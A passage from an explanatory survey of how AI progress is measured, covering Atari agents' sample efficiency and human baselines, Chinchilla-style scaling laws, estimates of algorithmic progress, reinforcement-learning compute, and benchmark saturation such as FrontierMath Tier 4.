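| Rainbow | October 2017 | 231% |
| LASER | September 2019 | 455% |
| MuZero | November 2019 | 731% |
| Muesli | April 2021 | 1,077% |
| GDI | June 2021 | 1,146% |

The median grew fivefold in 44 months, doubling about every 19 months. That is slightly faster than Dorner's 23 months, but five agents are too few to show that progress sped up.

### How much play a fixed score takes

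Dorner mainly measures sample efficiency, meaning how few frames an agent needs to reach a fixed score. He took the final median scores of four successive agents as targets and used published training curves to find how many frames each later agent needed to reach them. He then fitted an exponential to the lowest number of frames known at each publication date. Papers that set no record still add data points to the fit, so a long period without progress lowers the estimated rate of improvement.

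The number of frames needed to match DQN halved every 11 months. For the stronger targets, the halving time was as long as 18 months. Dorner also fitted the data in two other ways, one using only the dates on which an agent set a record and the other counting every day up to August 2020. The table gives halving times in months.

| Target score | All publications | Records only | Every day to August 2020 |
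| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DQN | 10.8 | 8.2 | 12.2 |
| Double DQN | 9.9 | 6.5 | 12.8 |
| Dueling DQN | 15.4 | 14.0 | 17.0 |
| C51 | 17.8 | 1.2 | 42.6 |

The estimates for DQN and Dueling DQN vary little between methods, but the one for C51 ranges from about a month to three and a half years. The lowest number of frames needed to reach C51's score changed only once in three years, so the data give little basis for estimating a rate.

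Progress was also uneven. It almost stopped in 2016, and C51 was only marginally better than Dueling DQN although more than a year and a half separated them. Dorner suggests that by 2016 researchers had used up the easy improvements to DQN and needed a breakthrough to find more. In 2017, C51 introduced the idea of predicting a range of possible future scores with their probabilities, where earlier agents predicted only the average. Other researchers quickly refined this idea and combined it with older ones, most successfully in Rainbow. In 2020 Dorner again found no improvement on the full set of 57 games, and the lowest frame counts in his data dated from 2018.

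Published training curves are a noisy record and can lead to either overestimates or underestimates of progress. DQN's published curve stayed well below its reported final score, which may make later agents look too efficient by comparison. Dorner had no training curve for MuZero, which reached 731% within 200 million frames, so he may have missed some progress. Most researchers also tuned their agents for the highest final score, not for the least amount of play. If they paid more attention to the amount of play in later years, part of the trend reflects that change.

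The counts cover only the final training run. OpenAI kept changing the network while training its program for the video game Dota 2, and a rerun with the finished design took less than a third as long.

Fan measures learning efficiency by dividing an agent's score by its number of training frames. This ratio makes the same agent look less efficient the longer it trains. If score grows as the number of frames to the power 0.28, training ten times as long gives 1.9 times the score, so the ratio falls by about 80%. Dorner's measure avoids this problem because it compares agents at the same score.

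### Simulated robots

Dorner repeated the exercise for simulated robots, which an agent controls by setting continuous quantities such as the force on each joint. Common tasks include making a two-legged "cheetah" run and making a one-legged hopper move forward. Some agents receive the exact state of the simulation, while others work from images.

The play needed for a fixed score halved every 11 months on average for agents that received the exact state, and every 5 months for agents that worked from images. Individual tasks varied widely:

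| Task and input | Target score | Halving time in months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper, exact state | 1,000 | 24.0 |
| Hopper, exact state | 3,000 | 8.0 |
| Humanoid, exact state | 6,000 | 4.8 |
| Cheetah, images | 400 | 3.7 |
| Cheetah, images | 800 | 9.2 |

Progress was three times as fast at the higher target for the hopper, but much slower for the image-based cheetah. The results therefore show no simple rule for whether progress slows as tasks get harder.

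The very short halving times for images are the least reliable, because that set of tasks dates only from 2018 and many of the papers that used it aimed specifically to reduce the amount of play. Dorner notes that if one of these trends continued, an agent would learn to walk from a single observation within six and a half years. That is almost certainly impossible, so the exponential trend must end before then.

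### How the average changes the winner

With 57 games, researchers have to choose how to summarise an agent's scores, and the choice often decides which agent comes out best. In a capped mean, every score above 100% counts as exactly 100%, so only games on which the agent falls short of the human tester pull it down. Kapturowski and colleagues report several summaries side by side:

| Agent | Frames | Mean | Median | Capped mean | Games above the human tester |
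| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MuZero | 200 million | 2,856% | 1,006% | 89% | 49 |
| Muesli | 200 million | 2,523% | 1,077% | 92% | 52 |
| MEME | 200 million | 3,305% | 848% | 98% | 54 |
| MEME | 1 billion | 4,087% | 1,185% | 100% | 57 |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 4,998% | 2,041% | 87% | 51 |
| Agent57 | 90 billion | 4,766% | 1,933% | 100% | 57 |

At 200 million frames, Muesli has the best median but the worst mean. Among the agents that played more, MuZero has the highest mean and median but the lowest capped mean. Its median doubled with 100 times the frames, but its capped mean fell slightly. The two MuZero results come from different versions of the agent, so the extra play may not have caused the fall, but it didn't help on the games where MuZero was weakest.

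A single game can greatly raise the mean. On James Bond, the human tester averaged 303 points and random play averaged 29, so GDI's 620,780 points count as 226,717%. Without that game, GDI's mean would fall from 9,621% to 5,744%. GDI scores below the human tester on seven games, including Pitfall!, where it reaches only 3%.

Such outliers don't affect the median, but neither do the exact scores on most of the other games, so an agent could score zero on 28 of the 57 games and still have a high median. Fan adds that researchers could raise the median by tuning their agents for the few games near the middle. He recommends reporting both the mean and the median. He also objects that the capped mean doesn't show how far an agent surpasses the human tester, so Agent57 looks better than MuZero by that measure even though Agent57 scores lower on most summaries.

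Dorner based his trends on the median, partly because more papers reported it, but the median can keep doubling without any progress on the hardest games.

### The last six games

Agent57 (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) was the first agent to beat the human tester on all 57 games. It passed the tester on 51 games within 5 billion frames, or about two and a half years of play. The last one, Skiing, took 78 billion frames, or 41 years.

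Some of these games are hard because points are rare. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent may need hundreds of correct actions before it earns anything, so random exploration almost never finds a reward to learn from. Agent57 therefore adds a bonus for unfamiliar situations:

reward = points + β × novelty

The agent explores when β is high and plays only for points when β is zero. It learns 32 strategies with different settings at the same time. Throughout training, a separate controller tries them out and favours those that have recently scored well on the game.

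Skiing is hard for another reason, the long delay before any reward. The player has to ski through a series of gates, and each missed gate adds a five-second penalty, but the agent receives its reward only at the end of the run. With a discount of γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for only about 0.004% of its value. With γ = 0.9999, it counts for 90%. Badia and colleagues found that R2D2 could also beat the human tester on Skiing with this higher discount, but using it on every game made the agent unstable. Agent57's controller can choose a different discount for each game.

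The human tester was also unusually good at Skiing. Random play scores −17,098, the tester scored −4,337 and a perfect player scores −3,272, so perfect play would have a human-normalised score of only 108%.

MEME, which builds on Agent57, passed the human tester on all 57 games within 390 million frames, 200 times fewer than Agent57 had needed two and a half years earlier. The typical game needed 35 times fewer frames, and Skiing 721 times fewer. The 200-fold reduction corresponds to halving the required play every four months, and the 35-fold reduction to halving it every six. Both rates are faster than Dorner's halving time of 10 to 18 months. However, they compare only two agents, and Badia and colleagues had not designed Agent57 to save frames. The first agent to solve a hard problem is often inefficient, which leaves room for a large improvement.

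MEME trains all its strategies on every experience, whichever strategy produced it, while Agent57 trains only the strategy that was playing. Kapturowski and colleagues also changed how the agent computes its training targets. DQN and Agent57 compute them with an older copy of the network, which keeps learning stable but slows it down. MEME uses the current network and skips updates that would push its estimates too far from those of the older copy. In tests on eight games, removing this change reduced performance the most.

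### A low human baseline

The professional tester had practised each game for only about two hours, and human world records are far higher than the tester's scores. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) proposed using world records as the baseline and argued that earlier claims of superhuman play might be wrong. On the scale that sets the tester's score at 100%, the median world record is 4,400%, more than twice the median of MuZero or Agent57.

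A program's percentage score depends heavily on which person it is compared with. In their first experiments, Bellemare and colleagues used a beginner who had never played Atari games. The beginner averaged 156 points on Seaquest, compared with 108 for random play and 665 for the best learning program. On the beginner's scale, the program scored 1,160%. Measured against the professional tester, who later averaged 42,055 points, the same 665 points come to about 1.4%.

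Fan argues that an agent should have to beat world records before anyone calls it superhuman. By 2021, GDI had broken 22 of the 57 records, more than any other agent in his comparison. The mean is misleading even when scores are compared with world records, because GDI's mean score is 154% of the record although it fell short on most games.

For a single game, a stricter baseline divides every score by a constant, so the doubling time doesn't change. It affects how far agents seem to be from the best human players. It can also alter the trend in the median score across games, because a different game may end up in the middle.

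Scores are also hard to compare because test conditions differ. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, showed that research groups evaluated their agents in many different ways. Groups differ in whether they limit a game to five minutes or 30, and in whether they offer the agent all 18 joystick actions or only those useful in the game. During training, some treat each lost life as the end of the game, which teaches the agent to avoid dying. Toromanoff and colleagues found that even small changes in such settings can change scores greatly.

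Training takes a lot of computing power, so researchers usually repeat it only a few times per game. Badia and colleagues trained Agent57 six times and most of its competitors three times. They averaged the runs and took the highest point of the averaged curve as the final score, so a lucky peak can raise the score. Kapturowski and colleagues also used six runs, and give a 95% interval of 1,085% to 1,325% for MEME's median score at a billion frames. This interval is wider than the gap between Muesli and MuZero at 200 million frames, so the ranking of two such agents can easily be due to chance.

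### Learning from two hours of play

The 2019 Atari 100k benchmark limits an agent to 100,000 actions per game. Agents usually repeat each action for four frames, so this allows 400,000 frames, or 1.9 hours of play. That is close to the two hours of practice the human tester had, and 1/500 of the usual 200 million frames. Results usually cover only 26 of the 57 games.

The benchmark began with an agent called SimPLe, which learns to predict the next screens from the current screen and the chosen action. It can then practise in the predicted game without using up its allowance of real play. The practice helps only to the extent that the predictions are accurate, and SimPLe's final scores were low compared with those of agents that had more play. In Fan's comparison, it broke no world records.

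Much of the early progress on this benchmark came from retuning an existing agent. In 2019, two groups adjusted Rainbow, then two years old, to update its network more often for each new piece of experience. It then reached the same median score with less than a tenth of the play. Dorner therefore attributes the improvement more to renewed interest in learning from little data than to new ideas.

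Retuning Rainbow in this way reduces the amount of play it needs but uses more compute. One of the groups increased the compute per frame 32-fold. If play falls to a tenth, total compute rises 3.2-fold.

The value of using more computing power to learn from less play depends on how expensive the play is. Simulated play is cheap. Dorner cites a system that produced a billion frames for $25 in another game environment, so a researcher who only wants a high Atari score has little reason to save frames. For a real robot, each attempt takes time and can damage the machine, so it usually makes more sense to use extra computing power.

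In later work on Atari 100k, some groups built better predictive models and others reused stored play more heavily. Another technique is to train the network on slightly altered copies of each screen, such as shifted images, which turns one training example into several. Some agents first learn to describe the screen from unlabelled images, then learn which actions earn points.

Kapturowski and colleagues consider this research important but warn that allowing so little play encourages researchers to concentrate on games where exploration is easy. In a game like Montezuma's Revenge, an agent may not find the first reward within two hours, however well it learns from what it sees. An agent can therefore achieve a high average score on Atari 100k without making any progress on the hardest games.

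### Is the Atari test saturated?

The number of games on which an agent outscores the human tester reached its maximum of 57 in 2020, with Agent57. The capped mean reached its maximum of 100% at the same time, so neither measure can show further improvement in final play. Uncapped scores can still rise on many games, including the 35 in Fan's comparison where agents had not broken the world record. A few games have almost no room left for improvement, such as Pong, where several agents had reached the maximum score by 2021.

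Efficiency has much more room for improvement. MEME's 390 million frames amount to 75 days of continuous play, about 900 times the tester's two hours of practice. The comparison is not entirely fair, because people already know what a ladder or a key is, whereas MEME learns each game from scratch.

MEME and Agent57 also learn each game separately, so what they learn on one game doesn't help them with the next. Kapturowski and colleagues propose training a single network to play all 57 games with the same efficiency. Researchers still use individual games to study particular abilities. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), for example, is about the game models that some agents learn and use for planning.

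## Language models: prediction error against computing power and data

A game-playing program can generate its own experience, but a language model learns mostly from text that people have written. Researchers have measured how adding computing power and text to training lowers the model's loss, the average error in predicting the next token.

### How training lowers the loss

A language model is a neural network with millions or billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. During pre-training, the model predicts each token of a text, and the training program slightly adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more likely. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

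Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give a simple rule for the cost. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and working out the adjustments takes about four more. For a model with N parameters that trains on D tokens, the training compute C is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Loss changes more smoothly than test scores because it depends on the probability the model gives to each correct token, so it reflects even small improvements. If a model raises the probability of the correct token from 1% to 2%, its loss on that token falls by 0.69, although its first guess is probably still wrong. On a test question, the same improvement might not change the answer. Researchers also smooth out the loss by averaging it over a lot of text. Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million tokens for this.

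### The first scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on web pages linked from Reddit. The amount of text ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found a power law for each input, which holds as long as the other inputs are not the limit:

| Input | Loss is proportional to | Fall in loss when the input doubles |
| --- | --- | --- |
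| Parameters (N) | N^−0.076 | 5% |
| Tokens of text (D) | D^−0.095 | 6% |
| Training compute (C), divided in the best way | C^−0.050 | 3% |

Changing the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 altered the loss by only a few percent. A model with eight times as many parameters needed about five times as much text to get the full benefit of its size.

Kaplan and colleagues also recommended that developers with ten times the compute train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice over the next few years. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

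The advice looks odd next to the table because loss falls faster with text than with parameters, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. This difference is a reason to favour parameters slightly, because the input with the weaker effect must grow faster to avoid becoming the limit. But the exponents for parameters and text imply a nearly even split, with the model growing 3.6-fold for ten times the compute. The advice to split the compute less evenly came from separate measurements of how loss falls during a training run.

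### Chinchilla and the corrected formula

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues argued that those measurements were misleading. Developers normally make smaller and smaller adjustments to the parameters as a run nears its end. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for these adjustments in every run, so a model measured partway through had a higher loss than one whose schedule ended at that point. Most of their models were also much smaller than those Hoffmann and colleagues later tested.

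Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters on up to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion, so with ten times the compute, a model should be about 3.2 times as large and train on about 3.2 times as much text. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same amount of compute as Gopher, which was four times as large, and did better on a wide range of tests.

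They also proposed a formula for the loss L:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having only D tokens. A and B set the size of these two terms, while α and β determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The sum of the two terms is the reducible loss.

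The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published for this formula were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and the paper had rounded its exponents too coarsely. Its constants implied an ideal of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20 and the study's other two methods supported that ratio. The corrected fit also gives about 20:

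L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

### What ten times the compute buys

For Chinchilla, the formula gives a reducible loss of 0.157, of which 0.082 comes from limited parameters and 0.075 from limited text. With ten times the compute, the number of parameters (N) and the amount of text (D) can each grow by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The two terms then fall to 0.055 and 0.049, which lowers the reducible loss by about a third, to 0.104.

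| Compute relative to Chinchilla | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss | Gain from the last tenfold step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.157 | 1.974 | – |
| 10 | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.104 | 1.921 | 0.053 |
| 100 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.069 | 1.886 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.046 | 1.863 | 0.023 |

The reducible loss is proportional to C^−0.178, where C is compute and 0.178 comes from αβ/(α + β). Each tenfold increase in compute removes a third of the remaining reducible loss, so the absolute gain keeps shrinking. Halving the reducible loss takes 49 times the compute.

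The trend over time has a different shape because training compute has grown exponentially. Gundlach and colleagues cite 4.1-fold yearly growth for notable models. At that rate, compute alone would cut the reducible loss by 22% a year, an exponential decline, and the total loss would level off just above 1.82.

The last rows of the table are uncertain because the floor has a standard error of 0.03, which is large compared with the reducible loss of 0.046 predicted after a thousandfold increase in compute. The rate of decline also depends on the text and on how developers divide it into tokens. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 in their own small transformers, which corresponds to a cut of only 19% per tenfold increase in compute. No settled theory predicts the exponent, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) describes the reason for the power law as still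 unclear.

### Small models that read more

The formula also shows why Chinchilla beat Gopher. Gopher's limited number of parameters added only 0.050 to its predicted loss, but its limited training text, 300 billion tokens, added 0.132. These add up to 0.182, compared with 0.157 for Chinchilla. A model with the best balance of parameters and text could have matched Gopher's predicted loss with about half the compute.

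Developers have since trained leading models on up to 100 times as many tokens per parameter as the Chinchilla rule recommends, according to *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026). A smaller model costs less each time someone uses it, and those savings can exceed the extra cost of training it inefficiently.

Suppose a developer uses the same training compute as Chinchilla to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 14 trillion tokens, 100 times the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters. The formula predicts a reducible loss of 0.214. A balanced model could reach the same loss with less than a fifth of the training compute, but it would have about 30 billion parameters and need over four times as much compute to generate each token. The smaller model's ratio is far outside the range that Hoffmann and colleagues tested, so the prediction is only a rough guide.

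### When text runs short

If compute grows 4.1-fold a year and developers follow the Chinchilla rule, they need about twice as much text each year. Starting from Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens in 2022, they would need more than 20 trillion by 2026 and more than 300 trillion by 2030. The supply of human writing grows far more slowly, and developers who train many times longer than the rule recommends will reach its limit sooner. Patel and Han already describe leading models as training on hundreds of trillions of tokens.

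If a developer had only Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the extra loss from limited text would stay at 0.075 however large the model became. A thousand times the compute, all used for more parameters, would lower the reducible loss from 0.157 to 0.083. With unlimited text, the same increase in compute would lower it to 0.046.

Developers can also train a model on the same text several times, and each pass is called an epoch. The formula gives no direct estimate of the benefit of repetition, because Hoffmann and colleagues used each token at most once. A model learns less from repeated text than from new text, and a large model can start to memorise it. Patel and Han report that training for dozens of epochs on a small, carefully selected collection works less well than training on a larger collection of lower average quality. Selecting only the best text therefore becomes less attractive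 as models grow.

Another option is synthetic data, which is text written by other models. AI companies use it widely, but Patel and Han did not test how much human writing it can replace. They argue that if it adds little, the main source of progress in pre-training will stall, because developers can improve a fixed collection of text only so much.

Forecasts of when text will run out are rough. A forum user who shared an essay by Beren, *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, expected it to run out between 2028 and 2031. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers data more broadly, including records of people doing their jobs, and concludes that shortages would slow AI progress but not stop it from accelerating.

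### The falling cost of a fixed loss

Better methods also lower the loss. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. They fitted a version of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula in which each parameter and each token counts for more every year.

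The compute needed to reach a fixed loss halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), which means it fell by a factor of 2.8 each year (1.8 to 5.3). If actual compute grew 4.1-fold a year and better methods made it 2.8 times as effective each year, the reducible loss would fall by 35% a year, compared with 22% from the growth in compute alone.

The often-quoted 22,000-fold improvement comes from extending this trend from 2014 to 2023. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did not observe a gain that large between any two models. Compute budgets grew about a millionfold over the same period, so on a logarithmic scale compute contributed somewhat more than better methods did. In another calculation, which averages over the order in which the improvements occur, larger models and more text account for 60% to 95% of the fall in loss.

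These estimates have the same problem as the chess regression, because newer models usually have both better methods and more compute. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, adds that companies choose how much compute and text to use partly according to how good their methods are. A company with excellent methods may be able to lead with a modest amount of text. Extra text would then seem to help less than it does, and the estimate of progress from better methods would be too high. If companies with good methods also use the most text, the estimate would be too low.

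Whitfill suggests that the published rate may be nine times too high. His main evidence is that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.04 for text, while controlled experiments gave 0.37. If he is right, the compute needed for a fixed loss halves only about every six years.

However, the two exponents are not directly comparable. The experiments used a formula with a floor, while Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues generally left the floor out because they could not estimate it reliably from their data. Exponents come out much smaller without a floor. For example, Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for text was 0.095. Leaving out the floor also shrinks the estimated effect of each passing year, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues report that the omission made little difference to their halving time. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first pass. His argument shows that the estimate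 could be biased, but not by how much.

### From three times a year to twenty

Later estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects several of them, including one by Aaron Scher and one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker:

| Estimate | Yearly reduction in compute for a fixed result | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, with updated data | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
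| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Scher | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI article, gives his own best guess as tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. His figure includes post-training.

The estimates vary partly because researchers use different methods. Scher looked for models that reached the same capability with less and less compute. Few models have both a known compute budget and comparable test results, so a rate based on a single pair can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, in a year.

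Ho, Denain and colleagues instead first estimated how much extra compute helps when the methods stay the same. They used three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, each with several sizes trained in the same way. They attributed the rest of the overall progress to better methods, so a smaller estimated benefit from compute meant a larger one from methods. Using the first two generations, they estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for the same performance by factors of five and four a year. Using LLaMA 3.1, they estimated a factor of 20, and they could not explain the large difference.

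The choice of performance measure also affects how fast progress appears. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used loss, while most later studies used test scores. Developers can train models specifically for the skills in a test, which makes progress look faster on that test than elsewhere.

Some estimates also leave out part of the compute. In distillation, a small model learns from the output of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original BERT model's performance with 3% of BERT's training compute. If researchers count only the small model's training, they leave out the compute used to train the large one.

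### Gains that appear only at scale

Even an accurate yearly rate might not apply to every developer, because the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grows with compute. Most later improvements helped about equally at every size that Gundlach and colleagues tested, but each was worth less than a factor of two, and their gains overlapped. At small scale, the separate gains of all the changes, including the switch to the transformer, multiply to a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement.

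Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to the larger budgets of 2023. They estimate a total gain of about 3,360 times over the LSTM:

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets |
| --- | --- |
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352-fold |
| From Kaplan's division of compute to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold |
| Other changes, which do not depend on scale | 2.6-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for 88% of the gain. Most of the measured progress could therefore come from developers using more compute with a few old ideas. If compute stopped growing, much of this apparent progress in methods would stop too.

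The rate of progress in methods also depends on which older model is the reference. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by 63% a year, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two, which amounts to no progress.

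This conclusion relies on a very long extrapolation. The largest transformers in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 compute budgets are several orders of magnitude larger than any the researchers tested. A slightly better LSTM would also change the result, since a small error in its exponent becomes a large error in compute when extrapolated that far. The experiments give good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but much weaker evidence for a factor of 352.

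### Better text or better models

Neither the statistical estimates nor Gundlach and colleagues' experiments separate the effect of better training text from that of better model design. Beren argues that what researchers call algorithmic progress within the transformer era is mostly better data. Patel and Han tested this by combining seven model designs, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo 2 in 2025, with seven text collections from the same years. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, because losses on different collections are not comparable.

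At Patel and Han's largest budget of 10¹⁹ operations, better text reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold over the six years, and better models reduced it 3.7-fold. They measured a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Independent gains would have multiplied to 44-fold, so the improvements seem to overlap, as they did in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

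Their yearly rate is about half of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate, perhaps because their models were too small to benefit from methods that help large ones. Small models also have little capacity to spare, so they probably gain more from carefully selected text. The 12-fold figure may therefore overstate the value of better text for large models. Patel and Han add that many design improvements matter mainly because they keep very large training runs stable, which a test with small models can't show.

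### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

After pre-training, developers use more compute to make models better at solving problems. In reinforcement learning, a model might attempt a mathematics problem many times while a program checks its answers. Training then makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Reasoning models are trained this way. They write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so they also need more compute to run.

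Loss on human text can't measure these gains, because the training rewards correct answers rather than accurate predictions of what people write. Researchers usually plot test scores against the logarithm of compute instead. A straight line on such a plot means that each equal gain in score requires multiplying compute by the same factor.

The first reasoning models improved results on science and mathematics tests as much as roughly ten times more pre-training compute would have, according to an estimate that Epoch AI cites. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* compares the improvement on some tests to that from the transformer, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate was equivalent to using about seven times as much compute. The tenfold figure counts only training compute, so it leaves out the compute used to generate the reasoning models' longer answers.

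Longer reasoning and more pre-training can be compared by the compute they use. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model reasons for 10,000 tokens and does as well as a model with ten times the training compute that answers in 1,000. At two operations per parameter for each token, the smaller model needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per answer and the larger one 4.4 × 10¹⁴. The larger model also needs about 5 × 10²⁴ extra operations in training, so longer reasoning uses less compute overall unless the model gives more than about 5.5 billion answers.

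The returns to reinforcement learning are harder to estimate. Anson Ho writes that developers publish too little about compute used after pre-training to establish a trend. He also cites 2025 experiments by Khatri and colleagues in which better reinforcement-learning methods made performance rise more steeply with compute, so the gains from better methods may also depend on scale.

Total training compute has also become a less reliable guide to progress. OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on training a smaller model further after pre-training. Patel and Han attribute many of the gains of the past two years to reinforcement learning.

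Reinforcement learning can grow quickly at first without adding much to total training compute. If it starts at 1% of the total, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9%. The next tenfold increase brings the total to about twice the original, and the one after that to 11 times. Even if every tenfold increase adds the same number of points to a test score, progress from reinforcement learning will slow down once it makes up most of training compute, unless total compute grows faster.

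## Language models: test scores, capability indices and task length

Loss does not reflect most of the gains from reinforcement learning, so researchers also track scores on individual tests, indices that combine many tests, and the length of tasks that models can complete.

### Why test scores follow an S-curve

A test usually mixes questions of different difficulty. A weak model can answer almost none of them, and a slightly better one adds only the easiest few. Once models reach the difficulty level of most of the questions, each small improvement adds many correct answers and scores climb steeply. Near the top, only the hardest questions remain, so scores rise slowly again.

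The curve can start above 0% and level off below 100%. On a test with four options per question, guessing alone scores about 25%, and errors in the official answers can keep even a perfect model below 100%. The steep part is longer when the questions vary more in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in ability can take models from getting almost none right to getting almost all right.

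*Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, early 2025) plots models' scores on two tests against their training compute. The first, GPQA Diamond, consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Most models trained with less than 10²⁴ operations did no better than guessing, and some did worse because they mishandled the question format. Above that level, each tenfold increase in compute added about 12 percentage points. On the second test, MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the same increase added about 17 points, but the models scattered much more widely around the trend.

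This slope describes only the steep part of the curve and doesn't account for better methods. If compute grows fivefold a year, a gain of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute amounts to about 8 points a year, so going from guessing to 94% would take eight years. Yet GPQA dates from 2023, and the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports a score of 94% for models that Anthropic released in June 2026. Anthropic considers the test saturated. Denain had already noticed that newer models beat older ones trained with the same compute. His fits excluded OpenAI's reasoning model o1 because nobody had a compute estimate for it.

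MATH Level 5 also barely distinguishes the leading models now. Mythos 5 scored 99.8% on the much harder 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad.

### FrontierMath's fourteen months

Epoch AI designed FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, to stay difficult for longer than earlier tests. Its hardest group, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reports that the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives three later scores, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the last one in the table.

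| Model | Release | Tier 4 score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best model at the test's launch | July 2025 | about 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | about 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 98% |

Epoch AI found errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems and published a corrected set in June 2026, so the 5% at launch is not strictly comparable with the later scores. The corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems, and Astra's score of 98% means it solved all but one. The jump after Claude Opus 4.5 also looks a little larger than it was, because that model was not the strongest of its time. Even so, Tier 4 went from nearly impossible to nearly solved in 14 months, and most of the rise took less than a year.

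A test that is useful for such a short time can't show a long-run trend. The leading models were too weak for it to measure their progress during most of its first months, and they are now too strong for it to do so.

### How an index joins many tests

Ho and colleagues addressed this problem by placing 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. They give each model an ability C, and each test a difficulty D and a slope α:

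expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

The scale gives WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reading, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 an ability of 2.65, so the formula predicts scores of 83% and 93% on WinoGrande, a gap of only 10 points. On a hypothetical test with a difficulty of 2.1 and a slope of 4, it predicts 12% and 90%.

Elo's formula has the same shape, with the opponent's rating in place of the test's difficulty. In both, only differences between ratings matter, and the scale has no maximum. But Elo uses the same slope for every game, while each test here has its own.

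An early model and a recent one may have no useful test in common, because the early model fails everything on a hard test and the recent one gets nearly everything right on an easy one. Models in between have taken both kinds of test, so their scores connect the two models. Chess testers link ratings of old and new programs through intermediate opponents in the same way. Ho and colleagues computed the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best match all 1,324 scores in their data. They used no release dates or compute figures, so they did not build any trend over time into the results.

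The best models' ability rose in nearly a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). A line with one bend, in April 2024, fits better. Its slope is 0.35 units a year before the bend and 0.69 after it.

The evidence for the bend is weaker than the near-doubling suggests. When Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected acceleration in 38% of cases on average. The slope also increased 1.95-fold, just below the twofold threshold they had set.

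### The Epoch Capabilities Index up to November 2026

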